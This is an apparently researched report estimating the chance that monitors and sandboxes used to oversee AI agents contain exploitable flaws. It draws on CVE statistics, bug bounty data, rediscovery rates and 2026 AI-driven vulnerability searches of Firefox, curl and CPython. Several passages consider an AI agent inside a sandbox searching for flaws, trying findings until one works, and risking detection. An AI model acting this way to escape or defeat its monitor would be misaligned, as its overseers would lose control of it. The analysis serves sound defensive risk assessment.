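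Mell and Spring's metric, published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looks backwards. It estimates the probability that someone has already observed an attack on a given CVE, using the flaw's old EPSS scores. Divide the time since the first score into 30-day windows, and let e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ be the scores at the start of each window. The chance of no observed attack in the first window is 1 − e₁, and multiplying over all the windows gives

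P(attack observed so far) ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)...(1 − eₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score shrinks in proportion to its length. The result is a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used.

In Mell and Spring's example, a flaw in a WordPress plugin had EPSS scores that were mostly around 0.05 and never exceeded 0.16 over 20 windows, but combining them gives a 70% chance that somebody had observed an attack. Small errors in the scores also add up. If a flaw had a score of 1% for five years, the metric would give 46%, but if the true monthly chance were only 0.5%, the right answer would be 26%. The result is therefore a lower bound only if the EPSS scores are not too high, and Mell and Spring list overestimated scores among the possible sources of error.

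Adding up the probabilities for many CVEs gives the expected number with observed attacks. The expected number was 1,006, or 1.5%, for the 66,125 CVEs published from March 2023 to January 2025, and 39,925, or 14.6%, for all CVEs. Older flaws have had more time to be attacked, but their estimates also depend on earlier and less accurate versions of EPSS. The larger total is more than thirty times the number of CVEs on CISA's much narrower list.

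Nobody outside the security companies can say how accurate the metric is, because testing it would take a large set of CVEs with the date of the first observed attack on each, and such data are not public. Mell and Spring state that the margin of error is unknown. They compared the metric with CISA's list and found that fewer than 60% of the listed flaws had a probability above 10%. They don't regard this as a failure, because so many flaws have low probabilities that some are bound to come under attack. But it does mean that a low probability for a particular flaw is weak reassurance.

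### Why exploited flaws are a small share of exploitable ones

Like the 5% figure for observed use, the share of published flaws that end up on a list of exploited ones combines several chances:

P(listed) = P(exploitable) × P(attacked | exploitable) × P(noticed and reported | attacked)

If 30% of flaws are exploitable, attackers use a tenth of those, and a third of the attacks become known, then 1% of flaws are listed as exploited. The listed share is also 1% if 2% of flaws are exploitable, attackers use all of them, and half of the attacks become known. If every listing reflects a successful attack, the listed share is a lower limit on the exploitable share, but it doesn't give an upper limit by itself.

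Exploit code gives a better idea of how many flaws can be exploited than lists of flaws used in attacks do. Flashpoint collected 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, and 19% already had public or functional exploit code. The 239 flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities equal 1.1% of the disclosures. For 2025, VulnCheck found exploits for 10,480 of that year's CVEs, while about 420 CVEs with 2025 numbers joined its list of exploited flaws, a ratio of about 25 to one. The true ratio is lower because some of the exploits were AI-generated code that didn't work. But many flaws without public exploit code may also be exploitable and lack it only because nobody has had a reason to write any.

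If we assume that 19% of flaws are exploitable instead of 1%, the 50,000-line monitor has 0.31 expected exploitable flaws, and the chance of at least one rises from 1.6% to 27%. Neither the 19% nor the 1% measures what an agent in a particular sandbox can reach. The 19% is more relevant because it reflects whether an attack is possible, while the 1% mostly depends on whether anyone wanted to create an attack and was caught.

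Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that exploitation depends on a product's market share as well as its flaws, since a criminal who writes an exploit wants many victims. VulnCheck's data fit this argument. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 163 of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, which run a large share of the world's websites.

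Sensor networks can also miss flaws that attackers use against few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited CVEs never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations. If attackers choose victims at random, a sensor network covering 1,000 organisations has at most an 18% chance of detecting a given one of these flaws in use. The networks behind EPSS are presumably larger, but they will still miss flaws used against even fewer targets.

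Patching lowers the count of exploited flaws by removing targets. Once most users have installed a fix, an exploit is much less useful to attackers, so a flaw that is exploitable on unpatched machines may never appear on any list of exploited flaws. Users don't have this protection against a flaw that nobody has reported, because there is no fix to install.

For the same reasons, a monitor with few users may have no CVEs because nobody looked for flaws. Suppose the prior probability that it contains a flaw is 81%, as in the OpenBSD 2.4 estimate. If a flawed monitor had only a 2% chance of ever getting a CVE, finding none would leave that probability at about 81%. If thousands of people had searched the program and a flawed one would have had a 90% chance of getting a CVE, finding none would lower the probability to about 30%.

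### Security products, sandboxes and AI infrastructure

The public record has nothing on monitors for AI agents as a class, but it does cover products that do similar work, such as security software, which has a poor record. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 of them in business software and infrastructure. Security and networking appliances accounted for about half of those 43, or nearly a quarter of the total. Mascellino reports that in 2026, security appliances and devices at the edge of company networks made up 14% of exploited flaws.

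VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited security tools faster than most other kinds of software. Its examples include Microsoft Defender, which looks for malicious programs, and FortiSandbox, which runs suspicious files in isolation. In one widely reported case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

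These records are good evidence that a program isn't safe just because its purpose is security. They don't give a rate of vulnerabilities, because none of the counts includes the number of security products or the amount of code in them. VulnCheck attributes the speed of the attacks to these tools being widely installed and having extensive access to company systems. A monitor for AI agents would have similar access but usually wouldn't be as widely installed. The records therefore probably overstate how much attention the monitor would get from outside attackers, and they provide little evidence about how much it would get from the agent.

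Sandboxes are harder to assess because the 2026 counts from Google and VulnCheck have no separate category for escapes. The 43 zero-days in business products include some in virtualisation platforms, which run the kind of virtual machine often used as a sandbox. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 3,127 CVEs in graphics processors and other AI hardware, including their drivers. It describes them as mainly memory errors that could let a program gain extra privileges or escape from a container, a light form of sandbox. These flaws matter for any sandbox whose programs can use a graphics processor, but the count doesn't show how many would allow an escape.

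Counts of attacks are especially likely to understate the danger of sandbox escapes. An escape is useful to most attackers only after they have got into the sandbox, so they have less reason to look for one than an AI agent, which starts inside. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, through a previously unknown flaw, is a single case, but it is more like the event being estimated than thousands of attacks on websites are.

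The public record of vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure is short and growing quickly. Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Of the 2026 flaws, 782 were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents and 212 were in software that runs models for users. Mascellino reports that Google had confirmed attacks on only a handful and had seen no zero-day attacks on AI infrastructure. VulnCheck, which tracks exploitation more broadly, listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, and its decoys recorded attacks on 10 of them. Dividing VulnCheck's 28 by Google's 1,500 gives an exploitation rate of about 2%. The periods and definitions don't match, so this shows only that the rate is not wildly different from the rate for other software.

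These frameworks are probably the best match for a new monitor in age and style of development, and many monitors will run inside them. Their record suggests that young AI software has many flaws once people start looking, which favours the flaw densities in the upper rows over OpenBSD's. But the record can't be converted into a density without line counts.

The public record is most directly useful for the third-party parts of a monitor, such as an agent framework, a graphics driver or a hypervisor. If one of these has a published flaw and the developers haven't installed the fix, the chance that a flaw exists is 100%, and an agent that can look up the CVE hardly has to search for it. Mell and Spring cite a finding that companies fix 16% of their vulnerabilities a month. At that rate, if companies don't fix the dangerous ones first, half would still be open after four months. VulnCheck found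 a median of only 80 days between a flaw's publication and evidence of attack.

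## Bug bounties and independent rediscovery

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its software. Lists of exploited flaws depend on what attackers want, but a bounty pays people to search even a program that criminals have no reason to attack. A bounty on a monitor could help estimate how many flaws remain, based on how fast people find new ones and how often they find the same ones. It could also help estimate the cost of finding a flaw, based on the reward it takes to get a report. That cost bears on the third factor in the chain, the chance that an adversary finds a flaw within a given search effort.

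### Costs and returns in bounty programmes

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or about $3,000 each. Mozilla paid a fixed sum per flaw, while Google usually paid little but offered a chance of a large reward. Bounty hunters found 28% of the fixed flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

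The full cost of finding a flaw is higher than these averages, because bounties pay nothing to people who search and fail. Suppose 20 people each spend 40 hours on a program and one of them earns $3,000. The flaw then took 800 hours of work, at $3.75 an hour. Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting typically pays less than a full-time job and that most recipients had received only one reward. SecurityWeek reports their estimate that bounties are between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. Unpaid searching presumably accounts for some of that saving, so the company's cost per flaw is a poor guide to an adversary's.

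Each researcher's returns from a programme also fall quickly. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. Within one programme, the frequency with which a researcher made a k-th find fell as k^(−1.85), while the researcher's total reward grew as k^1.40. Their product, the expected payoff, falls as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth find it is about 35% of its value at the first. Many researchers move to another programme, since they do better by moving.

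Yet programmes with more researchers did not seem to run short of flaws. The number of finds grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so a programme with ten times as many researchers had nearly 13 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the different skills and habits each newcomer brings. But they compared different programmes, and a company with more software probably attracts more researchers and has more flaws for them to find. Adding researchers to a single small monitor could produce far fewer extra finds.

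Discoveries also became rarer after a programme's launch, falling roughly as t^(−0.4), so the rate at ten months was about 40% of the rate at one month. Like the logarithmic curve fitted to OpenBSD, this curve cannot be used to estimate the number of remaining flaws, because the cumulative total grows as t^0.6, which has no upper limit. Some of the decline also reflects people leaving. In the simplest regression by Maillart and colleagues, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

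*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent data from Google's main bounty programme and its cloud programme. In 2023 and 2024, 487 researchers found 957 distinct vulnerabilities. Most reports led to no bug, and the vast majority of newcomers never found one. Confirmation is also slow, and Google had not finished evaluating the reports from January to May 2025 when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper.

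Reports written by AI systems make the number of reports even less informative. Writing a plausible report used to take some work, so the number of reports roughly indicated how much people had searched. Suppose a bounty programme receives 100 reports a month, 10 of them about real flaws, and AI tools then add 400 reports, of which 4 are real. Reports rise fivefold, finds rise by only 40%, and the share of valid reports falls from 10% to 2.8%. That fall can look as if the software is running out of flaws, even though people are finding more of them. Counting only confirmed, distinct flaws, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this mistake, but the count still misses any real flaw that overloaded reviewers reject along with the 486 false reports.

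### How often two parties find the same flaw

In 2014 two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other. It had gone unnoticed for years. If such rediscovery is common, an adversary will probably find many of the flaws that defenders know about. Two studies from 2017 measured quite different rates of rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is the RAND study that gave the average lifetime of 6.9 years. It used the records of a private research group that found flaws and built exploits for them between 2002 and 2016. The sample held 207 vulnerabilities, according to slides by Ablon, who treats the group as a stand-in for a nation state. More than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public in March 2016. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter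 lasted more than 9.5 years.

In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's flaws. The figure was 0.87% for a 90-day period and 40% when Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as a single period. The yearly rate may be too low. They estimated an average lifetime of 6.9 years using an exponential model, which assumes a constant risk of disclosure and so implies that about 13% of flaws become public each year. Part of the gap is probably because 5.76% is a median over years that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

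Logan Brown, who ran a company that sells such flaws, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about one year on average and three at most. This may conflict with the RAND data less than it seems to, because Ablon and Bogart found that flaws the group had bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average. Traded flaws may become public sooner than those one group finds and keeps to itself.

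Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at flaws reported to software makers and counted how many had reports from at least two separate parties. They included only serious flaws, though for OpenSSL this meant medium severity and above.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With two or more finders | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
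| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The numbers come from a corrected version of the study. The original counted some duplicates that came from a single source, such as repeated reports by Google's automatic testing system, and removing them lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The corrected version still omits some rediscoveries. Heartbleed is not among the two it counts for OpenSSL, because the project's records credit only one of the bug's finders.

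Much of the difference between the two studies comes from who was searching. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. The people in Herr and colleagues' data all searched popular products, often with similar tools. A flaw counted as rediscovered if Google's testing system and an outsider both found it.

Both rates probably underestimate how often somebody else knows about a flaw, for different reasons. Herr and colleagues could observe a second find only until the fix became public, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw. Ablon and Bogart could count a find by outsiders only if it became public, so they would have missed a second secret group that knew about the same flaw.

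Even a single dataset can give different rates. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says Finifter and colleagues found that 15 of 668 Chrome flaws (2.25%) had several independent finders, while Herr and colleagues quote a mean rate of 4.6% from the same paper. The rate also varies with severity. At Bugcrowd, another bounty company, it was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next tier.

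If a monitor's developers take a month to fix a flaw they know about, the AI agent might find it in the meantime. In Herr and colleagues' data, the chance that someone else reported a flaw within a month of the first report was 6.9% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android. In the RAND data, it was below 1% even over three months. The higher figures are the safer guide if the agent searches in much the same way as the developers, for instance because the developers use a similar model to look for flaws. This overlap makes an unfixed flaw more dangerous, but it also makes fixing flaws more useful, since each fix is more likely to remove one the agent would have found.

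### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of the total number of flaws, by a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams search the same program without sharing results. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, its 30 finds imply a total of 120. In general,

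estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 10 = 120 flaws. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different flaws, so an estimated 60 remain. The uncertainty is large because the teams found only ten flaws in common. A standard approximate 95% interval for the total is about 70 to 160, which leaves 10 to 100 flaws unfound.

The interval accounts only for chance. The method also assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw if the first team has found it, which is false when the teams have similar skills or tools. Suppose there are 120 flaws, and two teams running the same scanner find 40 and 30 of them, with 20 in common. The estimated total is then 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 different flaws, so they would conclude that 10 remain, when the true number is 70.

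The size of the error depends on how the chances of finding each flaw vary together. Let p be the first team's chance of finding a given flaw and q the second team's, with averages p̄ and q̄ over all the flaws. Then, approximately,

estimated total = true total × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + cov(p, q))

The covariance, cov(p, q), is positive when flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. In the scanner example, p̄ is 1/3 and q̄ is 1/4, so p̄q̄ is 1/12. The covariance is also 1/12, which halves the estimate. If the teams searched different parts of the program, the covariance would be negative and the estimate would be too high. Positive covariance is more likely in practice because some flaws are easier than others for almost everyone to find.

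Flaws that neither team can detect don't affect the estimate. If the program had 300 of them besides the original 120, the teams would still find 40 and 30 flaws with 10 in common and estimate a total of 120. This matters if the adversary is an AI system that can find the kinds of flaws both teams miss.

Bounty records are a poor substitute for two separate teams. Duplicate reports mostly stop once a fix is public, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated number of flaws too high. Participants who use the same tools or AI model increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a given programme. Ablon and Bogart similarly note that their own low overlap could mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both.

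Capture-recapture also needs more flaws than a small monitor is likely to have. At the flaw density of OpenBSD 2.4, the 50,000-line monitor would have 1.65 flaws on average. Suppose two teams search it and both find the same single flaw. The formula estimates one flaw in total, with none remaining. But if each team has an even chance of finding any given flaw, this result has a probability of 25% when the monitor has one flaw and 12.5% when it has two, so it favours one flaw over two by only two to one.

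### What an unclaimed reward shows

If a company offers $100,000 for a flaw in its monitor and nobody claims the money, finding a flaw presumably costs more than $100,000, since otherwise somebody would have done it for the profit. The attraction of this market-price argument is that it needs no count of flaws or lines of code. But a researcher who is in it for the money will search only if

p × s × R > c

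where p is the chance of finding a flaw, s is the chance that the company accepts the report and no rival got there first, R is the expected payment and c is the cost of the search. If nobody thinks the search worthwhile, the expected cost per find, c/p, is above s × R. With R at $100,000 and s at 20%, that is a lower bound of $20,000, not $100,000. The value of p is also only the researcher's own guess. If everyone wrongly believes that the monitor has no flaws, nobody will look, and the reward will go unclaimed at any price.

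Google's bounty data provide a rare test of whether researchers respond to higher rewards. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues report that finds in this tier rose from six in the previous 18 months (0.33 a month) to 20 in the next six (3.33 a month). Established researchers shifted to these systems, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined. Finds across the whole programme responded much less. A 1% rise in the average payment was associated with a rise of about 0.2% in the total number of flaws found.

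Other events may have contributed to the increase, such as Google's launch of its separate cloud programme in October 2024. But finds in two Google programmes whose reward rates did not change rose only slightly, from 14.9 a month to 16.5, so the increase in the top tier looks mostly like an effect of higher rewards. This supports the assumption that researchers weigh rewards against the time and effort required. It also shows that few reports are weak evidence of few flaws, since many of the 20 flaws were probably there before July 2024, when few people thought them worth looking for.

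Suppose the monitor has an 81% chance of containing a flaw, and a flawed monitor would have a 10% chance of attracting a valid claim within six months at the lower reward. If nobody claims the reward, the probability of a flaw drops only to 79%. If a higher reward made finds ten times as frequent, as in Google's top tier, a flawed monitor would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of attracting a claim, and the probability of a flaw would drop to 60% if nobody claimed the reward.

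The argument works only if enough people with the right skills take part. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, apply the formula for repeated independent attempts to a group of searchers. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. But if the program has ten such flaws, the chance that they find all ten is about 1%, and an attacker needs just one they miss. In their fuller model, a race between defenders and attackers, the defenders' chance of winning stays below a fixed limit however many of them join. A private monitor would probably attract far fewer than 1,000 searchers, and they could do little without access to the code or a working copy.

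Participants must also know what they would be paid. Google publishes maximum rewards, but its reviewers set the final sum after seeing the report. After the increase, the average payment in the top tier was $16,626, about a sixth of the maximum. Researchers who expected the average would have given up long before their costs reached $101,010. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by Andy Ozment, co-author of the early OpenBSD study, for a reward that starts low and rises steadily until somebody claims it. A researcher who finds a flaw can wait for a higher reward but risks losing it to a rival. If there are enough rivals to make waiting risky, the amount claimed is an estimate of the cost of finding the flaw.

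An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence that software is secure when someone else will pay more for a flaw. Herr and colleagues write that malicious actors are almost always willing to pay more than the software's maker, sometimes a great deal more, so an unclaimed reward for a popular browser may mean that the finder sold the flaw elsewhere. This is less of a problem for a monitor that only one company uses, because few outsiders would have a use for a flaw in it.

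Even if all these conditions hold, the reward measures what it costs people to find a flaw, and that price may not affect what an AI system under oversight does. The system can't collect the reward, gives up no wages by searching, and runs on computing time that the developer pays for. It may come across a flaw while doing its assigned work, and it starts inside the sandbox, with access that most bounty hunters lack. The market price could still help measure search effort. If specialists cost $200 an hour, a bound of $100,000 corresponds to 500 hours of skilled human work. But if an AI system can do an hour's worth of that work with $2 of computing time, the same search costs $1,000. The cost of actual AI searches is therefore better evidence about such an adversary than the size of an unclaimed reward.

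## AI searches of long-tested software

In 2026 the developers of several old, heavily tested programs searched them with AI systems and found flaws at many times the earlier rate. Most of the code had not changed, so this was close to a natural experiment in which the main difference was search effort. The increase suggests that earlier searches had missed many flaws, because otherwise the extra effort should have found little.

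### Firefox and Chrome

The Firefox browser gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. Mozilla and outside researchers had tested it for years, including by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves. According to counts that Willison, a software developer, took from Mozilla's chart, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in 2025, or 258 in all. It fixed 25 in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. At the 2025 rate, the 560 fixes from February to April would have taken 26 months.

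Most of the 423 April fixes came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not yet public. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 fixes in Firefox 150 to it. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs. The remaining 111 fell about evenly into three groups: bugs found with Mythos but fixed in other releases, bugs found with other AI models, and bugs found with techniques such as fuzzing. AI searches by Mozilla therefore account for about 345 of the fixes, or four-fifths. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

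An earlier two-week search with a weaker model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Before the later search, Mozilla built its own system for running many searches in parallel and discarding bugs that the model couldn't reproduce, so the better model accounts for only part of the increase from 22 to 271.

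The advisory for Firefox 150 credited only three CVEs to Claude, so SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 bugs were minor. But those three CVEs came from the earlier work, and Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself into a few large entries. Three such entries in Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on the type of crash and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. An attacker normally can't take over Firefox with a single high-severity bug, because they still have to get out of a sandbox. The 271 bugs are therefore much stronger evidence that flaws exist than that an adversary could exploit them.

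Google had a similar experience with its Chrome browser after building an AI search system in early 2026. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes across versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw, a sandbox escape, had been in the code for more than 13 years. Outsiders were also searching harder, and by March Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Neither Google's report nor Mozilla's gives the number of false alarms or the cost of the search.

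### Project Glasswing and the missing CVEs

Anthropic's own programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 and covers much more software. About 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview to search the important software they maintain, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

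By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 findings in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. By 2 November, the number of findings had grown to 37,966, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2%. The projects' maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws.

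Few of these findings appear in public records. Poireault reports that by mid-2026 VulnCheck could match only 126 published CVEs to the more than 23,000 Glasswing findings. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. On 22 May, about two weeks before Schneier's post, Anthropic had opened a public ledger that lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once Anthropic releases the details of a finding, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered them, but until then they can't check whether the finding is real.

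Most of the gap has ordinary explanations. The largest is a shortage of reviewers, who had checked less than 8% of the findings by late May. Anthropic also normally keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix. Maintainers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE, and some publish only an advisory on GitHub, which hosts many of the projects. By November, the findings had 503 GitHub advisories and 230 CVEs, and some findings had both.

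In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Its count of confirmed findings still includes flaws that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because the code is normally unreachable.

The severity ratings were also too high. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity also found 245 withdrawn entries in the ledger, compared with 202 fixed ones, and questioned Anthropic's claimed accuracy. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, so not all 245 are false alarms.

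Several of the published CVEs bear directly on oversight software. Anthropic's list includes flaws in Firecracker and runc, which run the virtual machines and containers that many sandboxes rely on. It also includes flaws in ClamAV and Suricata, which scan files and network traffic for signs of attack. All four are widely used, and attackers have for years had good reasons to look for flaws in them.

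### What the searches imply about density

The best program for comparing new and old densities is curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, because it is small, its developers publish every vulnerability, and many people have searched the same code with AI. Curl has 176,000 lines of C, according to AISLE, a company that sells AI searches.

Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has judged the results of several of these searches. In May 2026, Mythos produced five findings, one of which was a low-severity vulnerability. In June, a security engineer spent a week on the code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. Stenberg reported that one had been confirmed as a vulnerability. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes another AI search with 45 findings. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong.

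Seven of the 72 findings from these three searches (10%) were vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% is higher largely because its reviewers decide whether a bug is real, while Stenberg decides whether it breaks curl's security. At Anthropic's rate, about 35,800 of the 37,966 Glasswing findings would be real bugs, but at curl's rate only about 3,700 would be vulnerabilities. Curl's rate is probably too low for most projects, since earlier searches had already removed the flaws that were easier to find.

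Each search found few vulnerabilities, but they added up over the year. On 26 May, in a post quoted by skybrian, a links blog, Stenberg expected 30 CVEs before the middle of 2026, including 12 that were waiting for the next release. By 12 June, 18 were waiting, six more than in May. Another 22 were due in October, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). The total for the year to mid-October is therefore about 30 + 6 + 22 = 58, or 0.33 per thousand lines.

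This is ten times the highest density that Ozment and Schechter found among the OpenBSD versions, 0.033, which they counted over several years. At curl's density, the 50,000-line monitor would have 16.5 flaws on average and would almost certainly have at least one. The earlier estimate was also 16.5, assuming that reports cover only a tenth of the flaws, so that assumption no longer looks extreme for a well-audited program. Stenberg adds that almost nobody finds terrible flaws in curl any more, so an adversary could probably exploit a smaller share of its flaws than of those in the older counts.

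A more thorough method gives even higher figures. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, is more than 30 years old. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate its functions line by line into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The agents ran each translation and the original function on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and any difference in output meant the translation was wrong. They then tried to prove something that should always be true of the function. A failed proof often exposed a bug, because the agent had to handle odd cases that ordinary tests skip. A second agent then reviewed the work and tried to find faults in it.

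The review was necessary because many early proofs were correct but useless. For example, a proof that a function never returns a negative number also holds for a function that always crashes. In the first attempt, fewer than half of the functions that reviewers checked passed. Reviewers then began asking whether a broken version of each function could also satisfy its proof.

By 9 November the project had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Judging by the coverage of each component, the project had reached roughly a fifth of CPython's hundreds of thousands of lines of C. If the total is between 200,000 and 900,000 lines, the 55 serious bugs amount to 0.3 to 1.4 per thousand lines covered. Scaling up from 16% coverage would give about 340 serious bugs in the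 whole program, but the agents had covered much more of some components than others, and the remaining code may have more or fewer bugs per line.

Most of the 55 bugs are probably not vulnerabilities in normal use, since someone who can already run Python code in a program gains little by crashing it. They would matter much more in a monitor that ran an agent's Python code inside its own process.

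| Code searched | What the count includes | Per thousand lines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, new code in each version | Reported vulnerabilities | 0 to 0.033 | Ozment and Schechter |
| curl, Mythos search in May 2026 | 1 CVE | 0.006 | AISLE |
| curl, AISLE search in autumn 2025 | 5 CVEs | 0.028 | AISLE |
| curl, all searches in 2026 to mid-October | About 58 CVEs | 0.33 | Stenberg |
| CPython, the part covered | About 55 serious bugs | 0.3 to 1.4 | Andrews and Zhang |

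The densities in the three curl rows differ by a factor of nearly sixty, even though the code is nearly the same. A single search gives a density within the old OpenBSD range, while a year of searches by many people gives one far above it.

### The cost of searching and of checking

AI searches are cheap compared with checking what they find. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents each. Having engineers review them at 30 minutes per finding would cost $128,000, or $36 each. If a tenth of the findings were vulnerabilities, as in the curl searches, finding and confirming each vulnerability would cost about $360, nearly all of it for human labour.

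Developers have to review every finding to fix all the real flaws, but an attacker may avoid most of that work by trying findings until one works. An AI agent inside a sandbox could try them itself. Failed attempts may set off an alarm, though, so detection could be the agent's main risk.

### Whether the flaws are running out

People draw opposite conclusions from the surge. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. On this reading, AI is removing old flaws that will not come back. The other reading is that every estimate so far, including today's, has mainly measured search effort. In October, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that AI would keep uncovering critical flaws for years, according to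 TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026).

The 423 fixes in April showed that Firefox had been far from clean when it was getting a steady 20 or so fixes a month. The earlier rate reflected the steady pace at which people were searching. Mozilla also said that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The flaws had remained because there had never been enough skilled people to look for them.

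The jump can't show how many flaws remain, but repeated searches can. Suppose two equally thorough searches find n₁ and then n₂ flaws, and the developers fix the first batch before the second search. If each search finds the same share of the flaws present, the total at the start was

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If the first search finds 400 flaws and the second finds 300, the formula gives an estimated total of 1,600, with 900 still unfound. If the second search finds 390 instead, the estimated total is 16,000. If it finds at least as many as the first, the formula gives no usable total. Searches find the easier flaws first, so the number found usually falls faster than it would if all flaws were equally hard to find, which makes the estimate too low.

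AISLE has searched curl twice. Its findings received 5 CVEs in autumn 2025 and 6 more in 2026, including one for the oldest vulnerability ever reported in curl, which had been there for over 25 years. With numbers this small, the underlying rate could have fallen by two-thirds or risen fivefold. AISLE may also have improved its tool between the searches.

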